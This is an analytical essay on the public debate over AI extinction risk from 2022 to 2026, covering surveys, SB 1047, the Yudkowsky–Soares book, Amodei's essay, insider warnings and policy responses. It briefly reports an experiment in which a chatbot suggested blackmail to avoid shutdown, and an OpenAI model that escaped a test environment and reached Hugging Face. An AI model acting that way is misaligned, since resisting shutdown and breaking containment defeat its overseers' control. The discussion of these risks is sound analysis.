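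A team led by Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and again in October 2023. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability that the long-run effect of AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, stayed at 5 per cent. Only a minority of those invited replied each time, but the pattern suggests that researchers changed their forecasts in response to what the systems could do, and that their most famous colleagues' alarm did not shift the typical estimate of the danger.

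The two causes are also connected, because the technology helped persuade the messengers. Hinton said he had been impressed that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny, and Bengio attributed his change of mind to ChatGPT.

Recognised scientists probably affected what officials worried about. Without them, ChatGPT could still have led to a year of hearings on cheating, copyright and jobs, but von der Leyen would have had no sentence about extinction to quote. James Hansen's testimony during the 1988 heatwave worked in a similar way. In both cases, an event drew public attention and credible scientists directed it to a particular risk.

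Attention to the warnings didn't guarantee that governments would accept the downsides of acting on them. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement on extinction, opposed it, as did Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

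## The dispute over how to warn about AI, 2025 to mid-2026

Supporters of SB 1047 disagreed about why it had failed, and by 2025 their disagreement had become part of a wider argument among advocates about how to warn people about AI. Some thought the warnings had sounded too extreme, while others thought they had been too timid to make sense.

Nate Soares was in the second group. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalled that when friends were drafting the bill, he advised them to say openly that AI might cause human extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. One of them took the veto as evidence that this advice was "dead wrong", believing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

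Soares pointed instead to what national politicians were saying. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance had warned that it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Soares concluded that they saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. He thought the bill's supporters had encouraged this mistake, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask companies for annual safety reports, and listeners notice that inconsistency.

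Soares conceded that the same events fitted both views, and some evidence counts against his. Some opponents understood that the bill was about extinction and attacked it for that reason, as in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* (2024). A friendly account, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* (2024), also introduced it as a bill to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. In the comments under Soares's post, one sceptic could not see whom a stronger bill would have won over, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against the mild one. Soares answered that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he added that this might be hindsight.

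### What Soares means by courage

Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what you think the main danger is, not being rude. A person can do this while assuring a senator that he need not agree. Soares accepts that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash. He also advises against talking like a lone prophet. He says Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern, so nobody needs to present it as a fringe belief or sound ashamed of it.

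Soares's evidence is mostly personal. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also said that when he and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book, they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

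These results are encouraging for him but hard to generalise from. Most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment on the book, and people who dislike a book can simply not reply. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their view of what people would accept, but still wasn't sure that the bill should have been bolder, because success in 2025 does not show what would have worked in 2023. The sceptic in the comments thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from the effect of AI progress, just as Hinton's effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

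A former organiser at the campaign group PauseAI gave some support to Soares. The organiser had expected to recruit people through other complaints about AI and persuade them about the risk of extinction later. But when PauseAI got its material into Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000 people, nobody took it up. One failed campaign is weak evidence, but a useful check on the surveys in which messages about extinction ranked last.

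In the same comments, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that campaigners should call people who build advanced AI evil, as earlier movements had stigmatised slavery and landmines, because otherwise the public would conclude that the campaigners did not believe their own warnings. Others joined in, and somebody brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that such comparisons did not make him want to deal with the people making them. Barak took the risk seriously and had already ordered Soares's book. In this one case, the insult put him off talking to the campaigners but did not change his opinion of the danger. The experiment on road blockades found roughly the same pattern.

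### The book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. It sets out their argument about AI systems with unintended aims, tells a story in which an AI called Sable kills everybody, and proposes a worldwide ban. Under the ban, nobody could own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring, and publishing research on more efficient AI methods would be illegal. Countries would enforce the ban by treaty and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.

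Reviewers who already worried about AI were among the book's harshest critics. The review in Transformer (2025), an AI news site, accepted that companies must stop at some point but called the book a chore to read. Clara Collier, who takes the danger seriously, reviewed it in the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (2025). Scott Alexander (2025), who puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent, recommended the book on his blog despite several complaints. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), in The Argument, is by a journalist who had debated Yudkowsky for years and agreed with about half of the book. The least sympathetic reply was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, and their critics say their work will destroy the world.

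| Reviewer | Complaints about style | Complaints about substance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Smug, tortuous prose; self-referential parables; shocking talk of bombing data centres | No good explanation of why an AI with strange goals would exterminate people; too little recent evidence |
| Collier | Some condescension; irritation at having to defend basic claims | Almost no defence of a sudden leap to superintelligence; selective use of facts about current AI |
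| Alexander | An overdramatic science-fiction story; too much emphasis on military strikes | A plot that depends on an invented technique; little on how to get countries to agree |
| The Argument | Poor editing | Two unstated assumptions with hardly any defence |
| Barnett and colleagues | Parables and fiction in place of clear premises | No testable predictions; a weak comparison with evolution |

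Only Transformer's reviewer thought style was the bigger problem. The reviewer wrote that the prose did "not project competence", which was damaging because the authors wanted such drastic policies. The reviewer added that all treaties rest on a threat of force, so the authors did not need to dwell on air strikes. Alexander made nearly the same point. He would have said only that countries should follow the usual arms-control playbook, because hostile critics loved to quote the part about bombing.

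These complaints are mainly predictions about how other people will react. The Transformer reviewer disliked the prose but accepted that the danger was real, and admitted that some other critics had found the book "extremely readable". A reader asked in the comments whether the reviewer disagreed with any of the book's arguments. The reviewer had raised one objection, that humans keep monkeys around although getting rid of them might suit us better, and the reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of primate species.

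Alexander had a reason to distrust his own judgment of Yudkowsky's style. Years earlier, he and others had gently suggested that writing a Harry Potter story was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and Alexander still meets students who privately say it brought them into AI safety.

Alexander also reported how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains its bluntness. When he was awarding grants, he asked why he should fund it instead of groups with Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton on their side, and it answered "moral clarity". According to Alexander, moderates think a cautious message keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while the institute thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and ready to oppose AI if someone makes the case plainly. He noted that both say what they believe, and that each also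 thinks its own message is better publicity.

According to the writer for The Argument, Yudkowsky complains that the moderates sound absurd when they say that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to agree to voluntary audits. If a plane had an even chance of crashing, people would ground it before running any tests. The moderates reply that some extreme claims are bound to be wrong, and that it is better to study AI as it improves and regulate once the evidence is stronger. The writer had "no idea who is right" about public opinion, and thought it mattered far more whether the book's claim was true.

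### Whether the argument works

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a safety method must work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Whether they are right depends largely on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If it improves through many stages, people may be able to catch dangerous behaviour and correct it, but a leap from weak to strong would leave no chance to learn from mistakes in between.

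Collier objected that the book covers this leap in two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky answered that his argument does not depend on a leap. She disagreed, because without one she could not see why doom would be certain or why every current safety plan must fail. She also noted that the book relies on the fact that engineers grow modern AI by training instead of designing it by hand, yet Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to design it. The conclusion may still be true, but because he reached it under both assumptions, the way AI is built gives it little support.

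The Argument's writer saw the weak point earlier in the case, where Yudkowsky and Soares assume that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals. The writer suggested that most thoughtful critics imagine a much better ChatGPT, not a hostile machine they could outwit. But the writer took little comfort from this, because companies are also trying to build AI workers that act independently.

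Barnett and colleagues criticized the book's comparison between evolution and AI training. Evolution can change only genes, they wrote, and genes hold very little of what ends up in a brain. Training directly adjusts every number in a neural network, so they argued that it is more like upbringing. A child raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest, for example, will almost certainly condemn it too.

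Barnett and colleagues also complained that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence of alien drives, but say that friendly behaviour shows little because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies is plotting to poison the office. The comparison is unfair, since nobody trained the co-worker to seem kind and people have long experience of co-workers. Their stronger argument is that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, looks human rather than alien. One commenter replied that a superintelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

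Another commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so an absence of evidence from weaker systems proves little. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with almost no way to check the warning in advance. Barnett and colleagues called the result closer to theology than science, not just because it sounded religious but because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about all-powerful beings that nobody can observe. This objection would apply even if a modest professor had proposed the theory.

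### Experts who had not met the argument

Some experts may never have considered the argument closely enough to reject it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. One question was about instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as not being switched off.

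Field writes in the summary that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of the term. The detailed results are less extreme, because the 21 per cent includes only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had at most heard of it, as had 70 per cent of academics. Of the experts who knew the term, 29 per cent thought that future AIs would be mere tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of those who did not know it.

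Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The data are consistent with this but do not establish it. Knowing the term had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Some of the correlation probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary and work on these risks. People can also grasp the idea without knowing its name, and 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves.

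Survey participants read one of four short texts and then answered the questions again. The texts were a passage by Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention catastrophe. None of them clearly changed people's views. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, but the differences between the texts were too small to be sure of. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the readings should have helped a little more, but they took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

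Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. Field also did not ask whether experts disliked the people giving the warnings, so the survey results cannot be used to compare unfamiliarity with dislike. A few comments suggest there may have been some of both. One participant dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", while others objected to extending a trend line into the future.

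Even so, 77 per cent of these experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, whatever they thought of Yudkowsky.

### Amodei's essay and the backlash

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, wrote that when concern about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable, and that the subject had become a cultural quarrel in which nothing could get done. By 2025, in his view, politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, although the danger was closer.

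Amodei thinks AI systems might turn on people and says the subject deserves the attention of the best minds. He wants advocates to admit uncertainty and to ask for narrow rules that do as little damage as possible if the fears prove wrong. In experiments, readers tend to trust scientists who admit that they might be mistaken, which gives his advice some support.

But his evidence about the backlash is weak. He calls the claim "my impression" and cites no poll or study. He also doesn't name the people he blames, so readers can't check whether their language came before the opposition. Critics such as Andrew Ng had dismissed the danger years earlier.

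Other parts of the essay favour different explanations. In a footnote, Amodei says that the public seems very concerned about AI, unlike policymakers, yet alarming posts on social media ought to have put off the public at least as much as officials. Near the end he blames money, writing that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, so even the simplest measures struggle. He reports that American policymakers had largely rejected Anthropic's own proposals for limits on chip exports and modest regulation. Anthropic is a wealthy insider that prides itself on caution, so this is a rough paired-messenger test in which the calm messenger also did badly. Amodei could answer that louder people had already put policymakers off, and nothing in the essay rules that out.

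The best evidence for moderation comes from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic supported, require large AI companies to be open about their safety practices. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 a year later. This fits the view of Soares's friend that a weaker bill could pass. But it shows that governments accept less demanding laws, which is little evidence about whether supporters should speak more softly.

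In his 2026 blog commentary *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's account of the backlash a false narrative. He blamed the backlash on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, and on the passage of time, since people who have been warned of a disaster relax a little each year it does not come. He pointed out that opponents of regulation use religious language freely, and that the investor Marc Andreessen had called AI the philosopher's stone. Amodei's own essay opens with a scene from the science-fiction film *Contact*.

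Mowshowitz admitted that his own side had made mistakes, including the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and some proposed laws that would have covered models that were too small. But he thought most advocates had been restrained, and that their restraint had a drawback. Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" instead of saying that AIs might take over, which Mowshowitz thought made the warning easy to ignore for people who didn't want to listen. He added that Anthropic had used its argument for narrow rules against SB 1047, which was itself fairly narrow.

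Mowshowitz offers no more data than Amodei does, but some spending figures fit his explanation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors, had declared more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. People with that much at stake would probably have fought regulation however politely anyone proposed it. The pause letter and the talk of air strikes might still have made it easier for them to win.

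This dispute over style is partly about substance. Amodei says that the pessimists assume an AI fixed on a single narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers find that AI models have a mixture of humanlike motives. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says the number of goals makes no difference. He talks about an AI that wants only paperclips because that example is simpler, but says one that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would be just as dangerous. Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at Yudkowsky's institute, complained that the AI industry paints its critics as "crazy weirdos" without naming them, and so avoids answering their arguments.

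### Paying other people to give the warning

Some campaigners decided to change who delivered the warning. For about a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, governments and AI companies to take the risk of extinction seriously. By 2026 they were also paying video creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators, including former climate campaigners and someone who had made videos about books. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the pause letter, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

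Sponsoring popular creators brought ControlAI, a British campaign group, a much larger audience. All the videos on its own channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science programme, SciShow, got 1.8 million. These figures measure how many people a creator with existing subscribers can reach, but not how many of them believed the warning.

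Familiar messengers do not necessarily believe the warning. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us was silly, though he took the various views seriously and called himself a very optimistic person. Opponents can also attack messengers for being paid. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, and Andreessen dismissed the campaign as propaganda. Both questioned the messengers' honesty, whereas earlier critics had questioned Yudkowsky's knowledge.

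The need to attract viewers can also make a warning less careful. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. This is the sort of sensationalism that Amodei complained of.

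Transformer's article argued that the movement's real problem was insularity. In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent people in AI safety had named overly theoretical arguments and insularity as the movement's biggest mistakes. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, wanted campaigners to ally with people angry about jobs, surveillance or data centres. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagreed. He thought the movement's main strengths were the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. He also thought such a campaign might win laws on other AI issues but not on extinction risk.

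Recruiting blunt outsiders had already proved risky. John Sherman, a video producer who had taken up AI safety after reading Yudkowsky's article in Time, became head of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety. The centre parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

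On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written online about the danger of extinction and posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers".

Lehane had an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may think violence is justified, even if they learned this from a courteous professor. Transformer's writer replied that decades of warnings about climate change had not produced the violence one might expect against oil executives, perhaps because a large movement gives angry people something else to do. A march against the AI race in San Francisco that March had drawn a couple of hundred people at most.

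## AI warnings from inside the laboratories, September to December 2026

In September 2026 two researchers at Anthropic, the company Dario Amodei runs, each published a warning about AI, roughly a day apart. Millions of people saw the warnings, but critics found new reasons to distrust the researchers. This suggests that being an outsider may not be the main obstacle to such warnings, since these came from people who build the systems.

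### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and keeps improving itself, and of "gambling with our lives".

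Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He argued that private companies should not make that decision alone.

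Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed with him the next day. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

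Hubinger's job makes him a good witness on whether Anthropic has a plan, especially because his admission embarrassed the company. His job is much weaker support for the 10 per cent estimate, because nobody has a track record in forecasting human extinction, and the experts Tetlock studied were little better at forecasting in their own fields than outside them.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views. Similar estimates were already public. Hubinger's was in line with Geoffrey Hinton's, Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction.

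### Alarm, gaffe or marketing

Many people outside the companies took Hubinger's figure as a safety alarm. Axios thought researchers and the public understood such figures differently. Inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Passengers would not take it that way if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted another senator, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing.

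Others saw either a public-relations blunder by Hubinger or calculated "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

The warnings cannot have been both a blunder that hurt the companies by accident and marketing meant to help them. The marketing theory is weaker. A company might want investors to think its product is powerful, but it would hardly want its head of alignment to tell them that nobody there knows how to control the next one. AI shares also fell in the days after the warnings, though the fall may have had other causes and does not prove that nobody hoped to raise them. The theory fits Coxon worst, because he had probably given up millions of dollars in Anthropic equity by leaving.

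*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic, describes a broader charge. Accounts on X accused former employees and campaigners of running a paid influence operation, either to promote left-wing or globalist agendas or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Tyler Johnston, who sides with the people giving warnings, argued that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives were amplifying these attacks. He also admitted that many well-funded groups were promoting the message about AI risk and deserved scrutiny. Money on both sides is a reason to check the claims, but it isn't evidence of which side is right.

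### The case against insiders

The science writer Philip Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith but thought their jobs were no reason to believe them. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) appeared under the claim that people who work in the industry are less reliable commentators on it and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Ball noted that insiders exaggerate AI's benefits too. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, to the dismay of people who develop drugs.

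Ball's best evidence was a CNN interview. Asked how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Ball replied that he could have told that story without any inside knowledge. He also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been watching.

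Mitchell's account makes the incident a poor example of a machine that nobody can stop. It does less to weaken the claim in Coxon's resignation that companies under pressure were taking too little care.

Ball also complained that nobody had asked how Hubinger arrived at 10 per cent, a figure that seemed "plucked out of thin air". The objection is fair, but it would apply equally to a number from a professor with no ties to the industry. Ball did not compare insiders' forecasts with anyone else's, so his claim that insiders are *less* reliable needs more support.

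A few weeks later, in the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called Coxon a "junior researcher" and allowed that he and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers", though Hubinger heads a research team. He conceded that nobody could say this of Hinton, who told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". In the earlier article, Ball had objected that Hinton's views on AI and consciousness appal cognitive scientists. He argued more broadly that the industry had spent years teaching the public to regard its engineers as geniuses, so journalists did not know how to question them.

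Within days of Coxon's post, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had all called for slower development. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by The Intercept, argued that whatever these executives believed, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

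Lennard's argument does not depend on the executives' motives, so proof that they were sincere would not refute it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence against her, because they found that warnings about extinction did not distract readers from AI's immediate harms. But the experiments tested the public, and legislators have limited time, so a month of hearings on extinction could still crowd out a bill on deepfakes.

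Scott Alexander, the blogger who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, took on the charge of self-interest in October. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of it: that the companies are advertising their products' power, that they want to distract people from present harms, and that they want rules only large firms could meet. He replied that independent experts were worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. (Katja Grace's earlier surveys, which asked about "extremely bad" outcomes in general, had a median of 5 per cent, so the wording or the year matters.)

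He also noted that in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. That belief therefore cannot have come from a financial stake he did not yet have.

This rules out the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares, but his company's interests may still affect what he proposes to do about it, or when he chooses to speak. As Alexander noted, the theory of self-interest fits Yann LeCun better, since he runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. But LeCun held the same view years before he ran the company, so self-interest doesn't explain its origin either.

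### Too calm to be believed

In November the blogger Alex Wennerberg complained that researchers didn't sound enough like prophets, whereas critics had often accused Yudkowsky of sounding like one. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) assumed that the researchers meant what they said and asked why they had such trouble convincing anyone.

Wennerberg thought Hubinger had announced possible extinction "as if it were a fun little factoid". In a long post full of qualifications, another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, had written that there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop people from living normally, possibly because they were dead or enslaved. Wennerberg wrote that most people who believed this would be frantic. Nobody doubts that members of the protest group Stop AI, who have chained themselves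 to OpenAI's gates and lived in homeless shelters, believe in the danger.

Soares had made a related point about SB 1047, that listeners notice when a modest request follows a terrifying claim. In the experiments on tone, however, readers trusted plain and humble language more than strong language. Those experiments tested health advice and ordinary science, but nobody has tested whether a calm voice makes a forecast of human extinction less believable.

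Wennerberg admitted that people could accuse the Stop AI protesters of being mad. A messenger needs the audience to believe that they are honest and that their judgement is sound. Chaining yourself to a gate is good evidence of honesty but, to most people, poor evidence of sound judgement. A careful post with a probability in it suggests sound judgement but is poor evidence of honesty. If Wennerberg is right, telling researchers to be calmer or more passionate when giving a warning this extreme would only change which complaint they receive.

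About half of Americans believed that AI leaders meant their warnings, according to a Politico poll of 2,064 adults taken from 13 to 15 September and described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

### Pinker and Alexander

The longest public argument about AI risk that autumn was also about manners. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a public debate, saying Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough. Pinker declined in an open letter six days later, Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker published a reply of about fifty pages on 23 November.

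Their disagreement about AI begins with what intelligence is. Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity, like power, that can increase from animals to people to machines until it amounts to omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting, however clever it is.

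In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) said that his argument did not depend on a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He added that mental abilities are correlated in people, rats and primates, and that AI models good at translation also tend to be good at poetry and forecasting.

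He then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had joined a debate about whether larger models would learn to do sums such as two trophies plus one. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

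Alexander has the stronger argument here. Even someone who denies that intelligence is one thing has to explain why so many abilities keep improving together. But his argument shows only that machines will probably become more capable than people. It doesn't settle whether such machines would want to harm anyone, or whether people could stop them. Pinker's point about experiments affects how fast a takeover could happen, since even a brilliant machine would have to wait for some results.

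Pinker's November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), attacks forecasts of AI catastrophe. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Hollis Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points".

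Ball made the same objection to Hubinger's 10 per cent, and it is a strong one. Pinker weakened it with a jab about dates, writing that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the year the scenario's writers had considered most likely. He did mention that their median dates were later, but a reader could easily think they expected extinction in 2027, although the passage he had just quoted puts the killings in mid-2030.

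The remarks about motive and manner are harder to judge. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that AI worriers were afraid because they were male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy, and that people should laugh them out of the room. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and denied having called him names. He stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous" and said that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person.

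The distinction is sound, but Pinker had not always kept to it. In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that the people discussing AI as an existential threat shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He was criticizing their reasoning for piling one doubtful assumption on another, but the words in brackets are about who the people are.

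Alexander was ruder, calling Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and saying he would enjoy reading it back to him on a stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. Pinker used the taunt as the heading of his essay's first part and wrote far more than he had in September. These insults did not end the discussion of the evidence and may have prolonged it, though both men are professional writers with large audiences and little to lose by continuing.

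In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. If so, they were arguing mostly about how likely the worst outcome is and who had been unfair to whom.

### Washington's response

President Trump was at first unimpressed by the insiders. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end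 of the year.

President Trump's position remained mixed. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, and later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Transformer called them the strongest AI bills yet, but none had become law.

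This response was far more serious than the laughter in the White House press room in March 2023. Better messengers may explain the change, and in one case there is direct evidence. Sanders told Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were saying this, and he named Hinton's Nobel prize as a reason.

But insiders had given such warnings before. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million. He put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent, much higher than Hubinger's estimate. His departure drew no comparable reaction, so a resignation from a leading laboratory was not enough by itself to cause one.

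In those two years, AI had become much better at working on its own, at hacking and at speeding up AI research. Coxon could also point to a concrete incident, the Hugging Face break-in, and news about it was still coming out. On the day of the Politico poll, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had been probing the platform two months before the main attack. Coxon's post, the executives' call for a slowdown and the news of the incident fell within about a week, and the accord followed within the month. The order of events does not show how much effect each had. The warnings probably led people to discuss the incidents as a question of human survival and not just of computer security, much as Hinton's had after ChatGPT.

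### What the polls can show

Many Americans were already worried about AI before Coxon spoke. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Politico's poll a week after the resignation found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. The ten-point difference does not measure Coxon's effect, because someone can see a moderate risk of an outcome without thinking it likely.

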